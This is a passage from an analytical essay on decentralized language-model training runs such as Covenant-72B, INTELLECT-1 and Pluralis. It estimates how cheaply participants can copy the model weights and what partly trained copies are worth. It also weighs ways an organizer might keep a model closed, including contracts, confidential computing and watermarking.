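The published file contains the random starting weights, so downloading it doesn't expose a trained model. A client that joins after training has begun needs the partly trained weights. If the project publishes those too, the public can get them as soon as the participants do.

The table compares these runs with Pluralis Research's model-parallel run, which Fair Observer's *You Don’t Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) dates to June 2026. A newcomer to that run received only one stage of the model. Pluralis' *Startup sequence* puts a stage at about 900 million weights, which took at most a few minutes to download at 200 megabits per second.

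| Run | Weights in the model | Date | Who may join | What a newcomer loads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 2024 | Approved providers | All weights and the optimizer state, from an active node |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 2025 | Approved participants | All weights |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | Launched September 2025, reported March 2026 | Anyone, though competing takes eight B200 GPUs | All weights, from the leading validator's checkpoint |
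| Crowd-v1 (CrowdGPT) | 658 million | 2026 | Anyone with the public client | All weights, from a public file |
| Pluralis run | 8.6 billion | June 2026 | Anyone who meets the technical conditions | One stage of about 900 million weights, from cloud storage |

### The cost of a copy

The figures for Covenant-72B allow a rough comparison between copying a model and training it. The following is an estimate, and it assumes that the copier stores each weight in 16 bits (2 bytes) and downloads at 500 megabits per second:

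72 billion weights × 2 bytes = 144 gigabytes

144 gigabytes × 8 ÷ 500 megabits per second ≈ 2,300 seconds ≈ 38 minutes

That is less than two rounds of the run. The copier needs a disk and an internet connection, but no GPU.

The amount of computation used in training follows from the settings that Lidin and colleagues report. In each round, a node took 30 steps with batches of 192 sequences, each 2,048 tokens long. A round lasted about 21.2 minutes, with 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication. The whole run used about 1.1 trillion tokens.

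192 × 2,048 × 30 ≈ 11.8 million tokens per node per round

1.1 trillion ÷ 11.8 million ≈ 93,000 rounds of work by one node

93,000 × 8 GPUs × 21.2 minutes ≈ 260,000 GPU-hours

With 16.9 contributing nodes, this corresponds to about 5,500 rounds. A single server with eight B200 GPUs would have needed nearly four years.

Both parts of the estimate are uncertain. Covenant AI says it can't count tokens exactly because participants send only pseudo-gradients and can speed up their own software without telling anyone. If the 1.1 trillion tokens include only the work of contributing nodes, the total rises to about 380,000 GPU-hours when we add the active nodes whose updates Gauntlet rejected.

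However, the download may have taken much less than 38 minutes. Lidin and colleagues report that each node's download speed was limited to 500 megabits per second and that communication took 70 seconds per round. But at that speed, downloading 20 updates of 2 gigabytes each would take more than ten minutes. The two figures roughly agree if the limit was 500 megabytes per second, which is eight times as fast. Downloading the model would then take about five minutes.

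These uncertainties hardly affect the comparison. Someone who took part honestly for a full day with eight GPUs would use only 192 GPU-hours, less than a thousandth of the total. At least 70 participants each held the complete model, and on average each supplied at most 1.4 per cent of the work.

The finished model was good for an open-weight model of its size. It answered 67.1 per cent of questions correctly on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering dozens of academic and professional subjects. Meta's Llama 2 model of 70 billion weights, trained on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6 per cent. Private copying did the organizers no harm, because they released the model themselves under a permissive licence. Copying a similar model would cost the same if its organizer hoped to sell access to it, but the copying could then hurt the organizer's sales.

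### Why a copier looks like a participant

An organizer can't tell who came to copy the weights, because participants also start by downloading them. CrowdGPT's page on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, recorded 712 downloads in a month, but it's impossible to tell from that number how many of the downloaders went on to train anything.

Once training has begun, a participant who saves a private copy of the weights sends exactly the same updates as one who doesn't, because the copying happens on the participant's own machine. Gauntlet scores only what participants send. A guide on Learn Bittensor, a website about Bittensor, warns of heavy penalties for "bucket copying", but this means submitting another participant's pseudo-gradient as one's own, which validators can catch. They have no comparable test for copying the model.

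Inspecting the participant's machine also wouldn't show whether they intend to keep the weights for private use. A careful operator regularly saves the weights to avoid downloading them again after a crash, and the same file could be used privately later.

Leaving early isn't suspicious in itself, because a participant who loads the model and disappears looks the same as one whose connection failed or whose rewards didn't cover the electricity. Gauntlet's design also pushes people out. According to the Learn Bittensor guide for beginners, anyone who runs only the default training software will lose their registration, so participants must make substantial improvements of their own to succeed. Those who fail have still loaded the weights, so constantly replacing weak participants increases the number of people who have had a copy.

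### What entry conditions can prevent

A hardware requirement serves its purpose of keeping out people who couldn't do the training, but it has little effect on someone who only wants the weights, since storing them takes no GPU. In the Covenant run, it wasn't strictly a condition of entry, because participants with weaker machines could join but would score badly. The scores depended on participants' updates, and computing a useful update requires loading the model, so newcomers already had the weights before the validator could score them. Where an organizer does check the hardware first, someone who wants to copy the weights can rent eight GPUs for a few hours.

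A condition for joining can keep the weights from someone only if the organizer checks it before the download. Pluralis gives two accounts of the order in its run. In *Startup sequence*, the authorization service assigns the newcomer a place and a stage before supplying a link to the weights. The sample log in Pluralis' *Running Agora* shows the client downloading weights and then waiting for authorization. In the second order, a newcomer whom the service turns away already has the files, although in this run they would contain only about a tenth of the model. The client also needs a connection of at least 200 megabits per second down and 100 up. Pluralis' *Agora Client* adds a limit on network delay, which favours machines in North America, and a Hugging Face access token. The token ties the node to an account, but anybody can open an account.

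Approving participants gives an organizer some control over who receives the weights. Prime Intellect knew which 30 providers had received INTELLECT-1, could have turned others away, and could in principle have asked each of them to promise not to keep or share the weights. A smaller, known group also gives an intruder fewer machines to attack. But approval has no effect on what an approved participant, or an employee with access to the same server, does with the model afterwards. Newcomers to INTELLECT-1 copied the model from one another's machines, so the organizer didn't need to handle the transfer.

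An entry fee makes copying more expensive, but honest participants must pay it too. To deter copying of a model like Covenant-72B, the fee would have to approach what the copy is worth to the copier, and few volunteers would pay that much to lend their own computers. Organizers could instead ask for a deposit that participants lose if they misbehave. This can discourage false or plagiarized updates, which a validator can detect, but not copying, because a copier who submits sound updates would get the deposit back.

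## How early do the weights get out, and what is a half-trained model worth?

In a data-parallel run, every active participant gets each new version of the model as soon as the round ends. In the Covenant-72B run, this happened about every 21 minutes.

### A new version every round

The validator chose which updates counted, but every participant downloaded those updates and applied them to its own replica, so the organizer never had new weights before the participants did. A company that trains in its own data centre can finish a model, test it for months and then decide whether to release it. Covenant AI could not hold back its base model (the model after pre-training) in this way, because the last round put the finished weights on every node still taking part.

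Lidin and colleagues number the Covenant checkpoints by round, and the last is 6,190. The estimate based on the token count was lower, about 5,500 rounds, but the token count and the number of contributing nodes are both approximate. At 21.2 minutes each, 6,190 rounds take about 91 days. A participant who stayed for the whole run could have saved any of more than 6,000 versions of the model.

In INTELLECT-1, a new version of the weights appeared every 40 to 46 minutes, because the nodes trained alone for about 38 minutes before combining their updates. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, combining them typically took 103 seconds when all the nodes were in the United States and 469 seconds when they were spread around the world. In the Consilience run, a new version appeared at every step.

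Longer rounds would barely delay the exposure, because a participant can also save its own replica between exchanges.

### Published checkpoints

Participants can copy the weights without anyone noticing, and some organizers publish unfinished versions themselves. Prime Intellect released intermediate checkpoints of INTELLECT-1 along with the final model and the training data. Covenant AI did the same with Covenant-72B, under the Apache licence.

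Publishing a model's weights gives them to people who took no part in training, and the organizer chooses which versions to publish and when. It also leaves a public record, so others know the model exists and can test it. If the organizer publishes a checkpoint during the run, an outsider who can read the update traffic then has the complete copy of the weights needed to start following the run.

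Lidin and colleagues tested a published checkpoint of Consilience, a run they described as ongoing. It answered 24.2 per cent of MMLU's four-option exam questions correctly, where guessing would give about 25 per cent. It scored 76.1 per cent on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, where INTELLECT-1 scored 77.4. The checkpoint had evidently learned a good deal from its training text, but this did not help it on MMLU.

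Stopping early doesn't explain this result, because the Consilience checkpoint had seen 1.2 trillion tokens, slightly more than Covenant-72B saw in its entire run, and Covenant-72B scored 67.1 per cent. The two projects used different data, architectures and optimizers, so comparing successive checkpoints of a single run is a better way to find out what partial training is worth.

### How much a model learns early

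*ZGCM-1* (2026) describes such a comparison. A team at two institutes in Beijing trained a model of 7.4 billion weights in a conventional cluster and tested 54 checkpoints, without fine-tuning, taken between 0.04 trillion and 4.19 trillion training tokens. The table gives percentage scores averaged over five neighbouring checkpoints. GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems, and HumanEval of short programming tasks.

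| Share of the tokens seen | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 per cent | 26.4 | 11.5 | 13.7 |
| About 25 per cent | 48.3 | 38.6 | 28.3 |
| About 60 per cent | 56.9 | 57.1 | 36.5 |
| About 94 per cent | 59.5 | 59.1 | 43.5 |

On MMLU, the model made two thirds of its total gain in the first quarter of the run and 92 per cent in the first 60 per cent. Programming ability improved more slowly at first, with only about half of its gain in the first quarter. Part of this difference may come from the data, since the team added more code and mathematics after the first trillion tokens.

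The curve flattens partly because the model was small for the amount of text it was trained on, about 570 tokens per weight compared with about 15 for Covenant-72B. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained more than 100 small models from scratch and found that gains became small beyond roughly 80 to 160 tokens per weight. Their model of 1 billion weights averaged about 46 per cent on a set of multiple-choice tests after 20 billion tokens, 52 per cent after 80 billion, and less than one point more after 160 billion. Covenant-72B was still in the range where extra text helps, so a copy taken halfway through training would have fallen further short of the finished model than you would expect from the ZGCM-1 figures.

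### The learning rate and the last stretch

A mid-run checkpoint also differs from a finished model because of the learning rate, η, which organizers usually lower towards the end of a run. Suppose that a weight's best value is 0, and that each batch gives a gradient equal to the weight's current value plus or minus 1 at random, because a batch is only a small sample of the data. A step then gives

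new w = w − η × (w ± 1) = (1 − η) × w ∓ η

The weight never settles at 0. In the long run, the average of its square, V, stops changing, which means that

V = (1 − η)² × V + η², so V = η ÷ (2 − η)

With η = 0.1, the weight typically stays about 0.23 away from its best value. With η = 0.01, the distance is about 0.07, and the extra loss, which depends on the square of the distance, is about a tenth as large. Training with η = 0.01 from the start would be too slow, because a weight far from its best value would need about 69 steps to halve its distance instead of 7. Organizers therefore start with large steps and finish with small ones, in a last phase called annealing or cooldown.

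In *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler*, Dremov, Hägele and colleagues describe a characteristic drop in loss during the cooldown stage, which they call crucial for the best performance. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025) reports that this stage gives a constant improvement in loss of about 2.45 per cent for diffusion models, a less common type of language model.

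To measure the effect of missing this phase, Qi and colleagues compared checkpoints taken at 20 billion and 40 billion tokens of a 160-billion-token run with models trained for the same number of tokens on a complete learning-rate schedule. On the multiple-choice tests, the checkpoints were only about 0.3 points behind. The gap widened after the researchers fine-tuned all the models on the same 100,000 examples. On the easiest level of a mathematics benchmark, the model from the complete 40-billion-token run solved 18.0 per cent of problems in at least one of 16 attempts, against 9.4 per cent for the checkpoint. These models were weak at mathematics, so the results are limited evidence about large models, but they suggest that tests of an unfinished base model can overstate how well it will respond to fine-tuning.

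However, whoever holds a checkpoint can lower the learning rate. *Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training* (2024) reports that a constant learning rate followed by a cooldown matches the usual schedule, in which the rate falls gradually throughout the run. The cooldown can be short. In experiments for *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), lowering the rate to zero over 50 billion tokens gave the same training loss as lowering it over 100 billion. Marin, a project that trains models in public, used short cooldowns to measure how good a model had become, interrupting an 8-billion-weight run every 10,000 steps to lower the rate for 1,000 steps.

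### Covenant-72B before and after annealing

Covenant-72B's learning rate fell gradually from its peak to a tenth of that. In the last 90 rounds, which took about 32 hours, the organizers briefly raised it again, then lowered it rapidly, and switched to better data. This annealing phase used 14.2 billion tokens, 1.3 per cent of the total. About a quarter of them were ordinary web text, and the rest were instructions, synthetic web text, code and mathematics. Lidin and colleagues tested the model before and after this phase, and the table gives the percentage of correct answers.

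| Test | Before annealing | Change in points | After annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 62.5 | +4.6 | 67.1 |
| ARC-Challenge | 56.4 | +0.4 | 56.8 |
| WinoGrande | 75.7 | +0.2 | 75.9 |
| ARC-Easy | 81.2 | −0.3 | 80.9 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.4 | −0.4 | 44.0 |
| PIQA | 82.2 | −0.6 | 81.6 |
| HellaSwag | 81.4 | −0.8 | 80.6 |

Only MMLU changed by more than a point. Even that gain is uncertain, because *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that MMLU scores can move by 2 to 3 points between checkpoints of a single run. The table also doesn't separate the effect of the lower learning rate from that of the new data. A participant who left just before annealing already had a model that did about as well as the annealed model on six of the seven tests.

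The choice of data can matter more than this. Marin finished a 32-billion-weight model twice from the same checkpoint, taken after 83 per cent of the tokens, and used the same number of tokens each time. The first attempt used a badly shuffled data mix that accidentally contained GSM8K test questions. The second used cleaner mathematics data and some added Python code, and it raised the average over 19 tests from 63.0 to 65.2 and the HumanEval score from 29.3 to 42.7. Someone who copies an unfinished model can likewise finish it on data of their own choosing, and may do better or worse than the organizer.

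### Adding chat ability

A base model predicts how a text continues, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. Developers turn it into a chat model by fine-tuning it on example conversations, which takes far less computation than pre-training.

Covenant AI fine-tuned its model on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3 per cent of the pre-training total. If each token takes as much compute as in pre-training, this requires about 3,500 GPU-hours, or 18 days on one server with eight B200 GPUs. The fine-tuned model scored 64.7 per cent on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows precise instructions, against 40.7 for the 70-billion-weight chat version of Llama 2. On GSM8K it scored 63.9 per cent, ahead of Llama 2's 52.2 but behind the 79.0 of K2-Chat, a model of similar size trained in a data centre.

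The company did this work offline after the run, so participants received the base model but not the chat model. But much of the data came from open collections, and a copier could use the same kind.

Prime Intellect's most successful fine-tuning of INTELLECT-1 used only 2.4 billion tokens. After further steps, the model scored 38.6 per cent on GSM8K, up from 8.1 for the base model, and 49.9 on MMLU, up from 37.5. The team needed many attempts, including 16 fine-tuning runs of 1 to 3.3 billion tokens each. Together, those runs used at most about 5 per cent as many tokens as pre-training.

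### Copying at 80 per cent

Suppose a participant in the Covenant run saves the weights after 80 per cent of the tokens, or 880 billion. The remaining 220 billion include 14.2 billion for annealing. The whole run is estimated at 260,000 GPU-hours, so finishing it would take about 52,000 GPU-hours, or nine months on one eight-GPU server.

A copier can skip most of the remaining training. Annealing immediately and then fine-tuning the model for chat would take 29 billion tokens, about 6,900 GPU-hours or five weeks on one server. The copier would skip 206 billion tokens of ordinary training, which would have increased the model's total training tokens by a quarter, or about a third of a doubling. The 1-billion-weight model that Qi and colleagues tested gained about 3 points per doubling at a comparable number of tokens per weight. If Covenant-72B behaved similarly, the shortcut would lower its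 score on such tests by about one point.

A copier can get the finished base model with the least compute by staying in the run. The last fifth of the run takes about 18 days, during which one participant's eight GPUs would do about 3,500 GPU-hours of work and the other participants would do the rest. The table compares the copier's options.

| After copying at 80 per cent | Tokens the copier processes | GPU-hours | Likely result |
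|---|---|---|---|
| Stop there | None | None | A working base model, perhaps 5 or 6 MMLU points below the finished one |
| Anneal and fine-tune alone | 29 billion | 6,900 | A chat model about a point below a fully trained one |
| Finish all pre-training alone | 220 billion | 52,000 | A base model similar to the finished one |
| Stay in the run | 15 billion | 3,500 | The finished base model |

These results are estimates. Most of the loss in the first row is the 4.6 points that annealing added, and the rest comes from the missing tokens. The second row also assumes that the copier can put together data as good as Covenant AI's. A copier might still choose the private routes if the organizer had removed them from the run, or if the run had stopped early.

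A copy taken at the same point in INTELLECT-1 would have been less useful. Prime Intellect held the learning rate constant until step 74,700, about 80 per cent of the way through, and lowered it over the final fifth, so a copy taken just before that step would have missed the decay. Its holder would have had to run a cooldown, though the OLMo 2 result suggests that 50 billion tokens might be enough, a quarter of what Prime Intellect used for the decay.

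The value of such a copy also depends on what the copier could download for free. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, an open-weight model with less than a sixth as many weights, so nobody would have gained much by secretly copying 80 per cent of INTELLECT-1. An unfinished model becomes worth copying once it is better than the free ones, and a run that produces such a model might reach that point well before it ends.

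### Unfinished safety work and copies nobody can correct

Anyone who copies weights during pre-training gets a base model, which has had none of the later training that teaches models to refuse harmful requests. Marin defines "base" as a model without instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. The boundary has become less clear. For example, 27 per cent of Covenant-72B's annealing data consisted of instructions, though such examples mainly teach a model to comply with requests.

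A finished chat model may not have had much safety training either. Lidin and colleagues list chat, code, mathematics, science, competitive programming and agentic tasks among their fine-tuning data, but no examples of refusing dangerous requests. A lack of safety training makes little difference to a determined attacker, who can remove such safeguards by fine-tuning. It matters more to someone who gets the copy second-hand and builds a product on it, assuming that the developer has made it safe.

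Organizers also find mistakes during training and go back to an earlier checkpoint. Marin did so after discovering the test questions in its data. The INTELLECT-1 team did so when training became unstable after the run lost four of its twelve nodes at once. A company training on its own machines can delete the faulty version. In a data-parallel run over the internet, anyone who saved the faulty version still has it, even after the active nodes load the corrected weights.

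That was harmless in INTELLECT-1. But suppose an organizer discovers that the training data included private medical records, and that the model can reproduce them. The organizer can remove the records and repeat the affected part of the run, but can't correct the copies that participants have already made and doesn't know who has one. A developer who publishes a flawed model can at least put a warning on the download page. People who copied the weights from their own nodes may never visit such a page, and they may have passed the copy on. Even thorough testing of the finished model before its official release comes too late for these copies.

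## Can the organizer still end up with a closed model?

An organizer who uses data-parallel training can keep the model closed only if everyone who runs a node can and will keep the weights secret. The argument has three premises:

1. Every node holds a complete, current replica.
2. The owner of a node can read its memory and its disks.
3. At least one owner has made no promise of secrecy, or will break it.

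It follows that somebody outside the organizer's control can obtain the weights and pass them on, so the organizer can't guarantee a closed model.

A model with thirty copies can stay closed, but only if all thirty holders deserve the organizer's trust, because one leak is enough to release the weights. If each of n participants independently has a probability p of leaking them, the probability that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, which gives the following percentages.

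| Participants | Each has a 1 per cent chance of leaking | Each has a 0.1 per cent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95 | 99.5 |
| 30 (as in INTELLECT-1) | 74 | 97 |
| 70 (as in Covenant-72B) | 49 | 93 |

The probabilities are invented, and real participants differ from one another. The table probably understates the risk of a leak in permissionless runs, because someone who wants to leak the weights can join for that purpose.

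An organizer can keep the model closed only by changing one of the conditions that expose its weights. Splitting the model across nodes, as Pluralis did, prevents any node from having a full replica, but the participants then have to exchange far more data. The other options leave a full replica on each node and change who owns the nodes, what the owners have promised, or what they can read.

### One organization owns every node

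The simplest way to keep the model closed is to have no outside participants. Google DeepMind uses methods from the DiLoCo family this way. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that the company trained a 12-billion-weight model across four US regions, over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization.

The method produces as many copies of the model as a volunteer run would, one for each group of machines, or learner. According to *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, each learner also copies its model to the host computers' main memory after every step, and the central synchronizer keeps the global weights on machines without GPUs or other AI chips. A learner that has been offline for a long time gets the current state from another learner, much as newcomers to INTELLECT-1 did. With 12 billion weights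 at 16 bits each, every copy takes about 24 gigabytes. Anyone with access to a single learner could copy the whole model, but only Google's staff and contractors have that access.

These experiments used versions of Gemma 4, and Google publishes the weights of its Gemma models. But the method lets the company choose whether to publish the weights. Google could have kept the 12-billion-weight model private, whereas Covenant AI couldn't have done so with its base model.

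Companies spread training over several sites mainly because the electricity available at each one is limited. Cooling and floor space also limit individual sites, according to Tom's Hardware's *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters past single data centers*. Google has introduced a network architecture, Virgo, that is meant to let a whole campus work as one system, and Cisco and Marvell are developing equipment to connect more distant sites. DiLoCo-type methods reduce the need for this equipment. In a simulation with eight data centres, Douillard puts the bandwidth they require at 0.84 gigabits per second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism.

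Decoupled DiLoCo can also use spare capacity available for only part of the day. The researchers trained a model of 2 billion weights with four permanent learners and added up to twelve more for half of the work. With all twelve, training took 0.62 times as long as without them, and the model's test scores hardly changed. With ordinary data parallelism, the ratio was 0.80. A company might want to rent such spare capacity wherever it is cheap. But every additional learner needs the whole model, however briefly it takes part, so the owners of the rented machines would have access to the weights.

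Many AI developers already accept that risk when they rent computers from cloud companies. The provider's staff can physically reach the machines, and the developer relies on a contract and on the provider's interest in keeping its other customers. A volunteer run with thirty approved participants requires the same kind of trust in many more parties, most of whom have less to lose.

A developer with enough money can avoid the larger group. Axios (2026) reported in August that Core Automation, an AI company that former OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek founded this year, was looking to raise up to $500 million. The estimate for Covenant-72B was 260,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $780,000 at an assumed rental price of $3 per GPU-hour, or about 0.16% of $500 million. Failed experiments and salaries would add to the cost, but a company that can raise that much has little reason to involve strangers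 in training a closed model of that size. Training a closed model with outside participants mainly appeals to organizers who can't afford the computers, and they are also the least able to enforce a contract.

### Approved participants and contracts

An organizer that needs outside machines can choose whose machines to use and have the owners sign a confidentiality agreement. The agreement might forbid participants from copying the weights except for training, require them to delete everything when the run ends, allow inspections, and set a financial penalty for a breach.

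Such terms work best with organizations. A cloud provider or a university has assets that a court can seize and a reputation to protect, and it may hope to take part in the next run. It probably also has staff who make sure it keeps its agreements. An individual with a rack of GPUs may have none of these. If someone leaked a model that had cost $780,000 to train, few individuals could pay the damages, and the organizer might have to sue in another country. INTELLECT-1's 30 providers, for example, had machines in five countries.

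A model's weights can leak even when a company chooses who receives them. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers who applied and accepted a noncommercial licence. About a week later, somebody posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that helped people get the files, but copies continued to circulate.

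In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer. The customer had presumably meant to respect Mistral's terms, but an agreement with an organization works only if everyone there who can reach the files follows it.

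The organizer can't use a contract to recover the weights once they are public. People who download them from a file-sharing network haven't signed it, so the organizer would need some other legal claim against them. It would also have to identify them, and there may be thousands. Even before a leak, the organizer can't check whether participants have deleted their copies, because anyone could keep a copy offline. A contract also doesn't stop an intruder from stealing the weights from a participant who meant to honor it.

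Judging by the table, smaller groups are safer, but they bring fewer computers. Cutting the list from 70 participants to five well-known companies reduces the risk considerably, but the organizer is then close to renting from a few cloud providers and has lost much of the reason for training on other people's machines.

### Hiding the memory from its owner

An organizer might instead try to stop owners from reading the weights on their own machines. The cheapest approach is to distribute a training program that keeps the weights encrypted on disk and decrypts them only while it runs. However, ordinary GPUs can't calculate with encrypted numbers, so the readable weights have to be in memory during training. The owner controls the operating system and can copy that memory or alter the program to save the weights. Video game publishers have the same problem with copy protection, which usually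 delays copying but doesn't prevent it.

Homomorphic encryption makes it possible to calculate directly with encrypted data. In principle, a node could use it to train a model whose weights the node's owner could never read. But it typically makes computation at least thousands of times slower, so nobody could train a large model with it.

Confidential computing is more practical. It relies on special circuits in the processor and was developed mainly for cloud customers who don't want the provider to see their data. In a training run, it would work roughly as follows:

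1. The processor sets aside a protected area of memory and encrypts its contents with a key that the operating system can't read.
2. The processor signs a statement, called an attestation, that identifies the software in the protected area. The organizer checks the signature against the chip manufacturer's records.
3. If the software is the unmodified training program, the organizer sends it the key to the weights.
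4. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area, trains the model and encrypts everything that leaves.

The owner still has the machine and can switch it off, but should see only encrypted data.

This protection has to cover the whole run. Anyone with one old checkpoint can apply the later updates to it and get the current weights, so the nodes must also encrypt their pseudo-gradients. New nodes must pass the check before they receive the weights, and the validator that scores the updates must either run in a protected area or belong to the organizer. Gauntlet's 2025 run would have needed a different design to keep its model closed, because anyone could read the updates.

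The H100 was Nvidia's first GPU to support confidential computing. Its design assumes that the chip and the memory in the same package are safe, and the GPU and the main processor encrypt the data they send each other. In 2025, researchers at the University of Southern California measured how much this protection slowed data-parallel training on four H100s. With the protection on, each training step took eight times as long on average, and almost 42 times as long in the worst case. Training slowed because the GPUs had to encrypt and check every message they sent each other, and data-parallel GPUs exchange a complete set of gradients at each step.

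DiLoCo would avoid most of this overhead between nodes, because they communicate rarely. A Covenant participant sends one 2-gigabyte message per round, which an ordinary processor can encrypt in a few seconds. The overhead would remain inside each node, where the GPUs would have to encrypt the slices of the replica that they exchange at every layer.

Newer chips handle this better. Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 GPUs that Covenant AI required, encrypts the links between GPUs in hardware, and Nvidia says the chips run almost as fast with this protection as without it. In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its next system, Vera Rubin NVL72, would extend the protection to an entire rack of 72 GPUs. If Nvidia's claims hold up for training, speed will no longer be the main objection for participants who own the latest data-centre hardware. Gaming cards don't offer the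 feature, so a run that required it would exclude hobbyists.

Physical access is a more serious weakness. Confidential computing protects well against an attacker who controls a machine's software, but a node's owner can also open the case. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and elsewhere published an attack called TEE.fail. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they observed the traffic between a server's processor and its memory and recovered the machine's attestation keys. An attacker with those keys can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. The researchers showed that the attack also undermines Nvidia's GPU protection, because an organizer who accepts the forged attestation will send its data to an unprotected machine.

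Intel and AMD, whose processors the attack affected, consider physical attacks of this kind outside the scope of their protections. That's reasonable for a cloud data centre with guards and cameras, where the provider doesn't want to take its own servers apart. In a volunteer run, the person the organizer needs to keep out may have the server at home and unlimited time to attack it. A successful attack on one machine would expose the whole model, because that machine has a full replica.

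An organizer could accept only machines in recognized data centres, where the person renting a server can't physically open it. This would stop many copiers, since both the renter and the data-centre operator would face obstacles. The organizer would still have to trust the operator, and participants could no longer use their home computers. Confidential computing therefore works best together with approval and contracts. It protects against a hacker or a dishonest employee with a password better than a promise does, but it doesn't make an anonymous participant trustworthy.

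### Marked copies

If the organizer can't prevent copying, it might at least find out who leaked the weights. It could slightly change a few thousand weights in each participant's replica, using a different pattern for each person, and compare any leaked copy with its list of patterns. The Mistral model that leaked in 2024 was watermarked, according to Mensch. The watermark didn't stop the leak, and the model remained available.

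Marks are harder to use in data-parallel training, where the nodes are supposed to have the same weights. Suppose the shared value of a weight is 0.85, and the organizer gives Alice 0.86 and Bob 0.84. If the nodes apply the combined updates to their own copies, both marks survive, because each node subtracts the same numbers. The marks also cancel out in the pseudo-gradients, so they needn't disrupt the arithmetic if they are small enough not to affect the model.

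But Alice and Bob can compare their copies. Any weight that differs is probably marked, and averaging the two values gives 0.85, the original value. One person can do the same by joining twice under different names. More elaborate marks can survive some comparisons, but the organizer has to make them larger or spread them over more weights.

Rounding can erase very small marks. In the 16-bit format that developers commonly use for training, neighbouring values around 0.85 are about 0.004 apart, so a change of 0.0001 would disappear. Someone who leaks a model may also store it at even lower precision or fine-tune it first, which disturbs the marks further.

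The way replicas spread also makes it hard to trace leaks by marking each participant's copy. In INTELLECT-1, a newcomer would have received the same mark as the participant who supplied the copy, so a leaked copy could not have shown which of them leaked it. In a run like Covenant-72B, the organizer could mark the checkpoint it gives each newcomer, but a participant who was there from the beginning could apply every combined update to the public random weights and get an unmarked copy. To prevent this, the organizer would have to send each node a slightly different version of every update, and the nodes could then no longer exchange updates directly.

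A mark that survives identifies only a copy, and the organizer still has to connect that copy to a person. In a permissionless run, the organizer may know only a participant's blockchain identity. An approved participant can say that somebody stole the file. Marks are most useful when the organizer has a signed agreement with a known company, because they provide evidence for a legal claim. The company may also take better care of its copy if it knows a leak could be traced to it.

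### Finishing the model in private

An organizer can also accept that participants will have the base model and keep only the finished version closed. After the last round, it would fine-tune the weights on its own machines and sell access to the result. Covenant AI fine-tuned its model offline in this way, although it then released the chat model as well. The argument from the three premises still applies to the base model, but the organizer would have a fine-tuned model that participants don't have.

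The pre-training method shouldn't prevent an organizer from fine-tuning the model afterwards. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* compares three models of 5 billion weights after the same light fine-tuning. One came from ordinary data-parallel training and two from Decoupled DiLoCo, one of which had trained through simulated hardware failures. The ordinary model scored 21.4 per cent on a difficult test of knowledge, against 18.6 and 18.3 for the DiLoCo models. On GSM8K mathematics problems it scored 23.8, against 35.4 and 28.7, and the three were about equal at programming. With only three models and differences in both directions, the results don't favour either method, but they suggest that an organizer can fine-tune a base model from a DiLoCo run as usual. In an earlier experiment by Acker and colleagues, however, their version of DiLoCo produced a worse model in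 pre-training, and fine-tuning did not close the gap.

The commercial value of private finishing depends on how hard it is to imitate. For a model like Covenant-72B, imitation is fairly easy, because a participant who kept the base model could cheaply make a comparable chat model, largely from open data. If the organizer sold access to its own version, a competitor could also train on that version's answers, although the terms of use would probably forbid it.

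An organizer with good private data has a better chance of keeping its final model closed. Suppose a hospital group trains a general model with volunteers and then fine-tunes it on its own records, which no participant has seen. Participants could copy the general model, but they couldn't reproduce the specialized one without similar records. The same goes for a company with years of customer conversations or a large staff of experts who write examples. In such cases the final model's advantage comes mainly from the private data, so the organizer loses little if the base model is public.

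The organizer could also do the end of pre-training privately. In the Covenant run, however, doing the last fifth in-house would have put the organizer only about a point ahead of a participant who left at 80 per cent and went straight to annealing and fine-tuning. A larger private share would protect more of the model's value, but the organizer would have to supply the computing for it, and it had asked outsiders for help because it lacked computers.

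### When finishing needs outside machines

Private finishing becomes much more expensive when it involves a lot of reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts a task many times, such as solving a math problem. A program scores the attempts, and a training step adjusts the weights to make the successful ones more likely. Developers use reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

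Most of the work is generating the attempts, known as rollouts, which often take more than 90 per cent of the run's time according to Pluralis' *RL Post-Training on Macs*. The gradient step runs on a data-centre GPU, while the rollouts can run on cheaper machines with enough memory, such as Apple's Macs. Pluralis has a commercial interest because it sells a way to split the work like this, but the split is common in the field.

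Suppose a run takes 100,000 machine-hours, 90 per cent of them spent on rollouts. If volunteers generate the rollouts, the organizer has to supply only 10,000 hours. But a machine needs the model's complete weights to generate rollouts, so the volunteers receive them just as nodes in a DiLoCo run do, even though they don't compute gradients or exchange pseudo-gradients. To keep the finished model to itself, the organizer has to supply all 100,000 hours.

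Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 was organized in this way. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 409*, describes it as a decentralized run for a model of 32 billion weights that was meant to compete with modern reasoning models. Prime Intellect didn't train the model from scratch. It started with QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and improved it with reinforcement learning. The work went round in a loop:

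1. Training machines computed a new version of the weights and sent it out through a network of relay servers.
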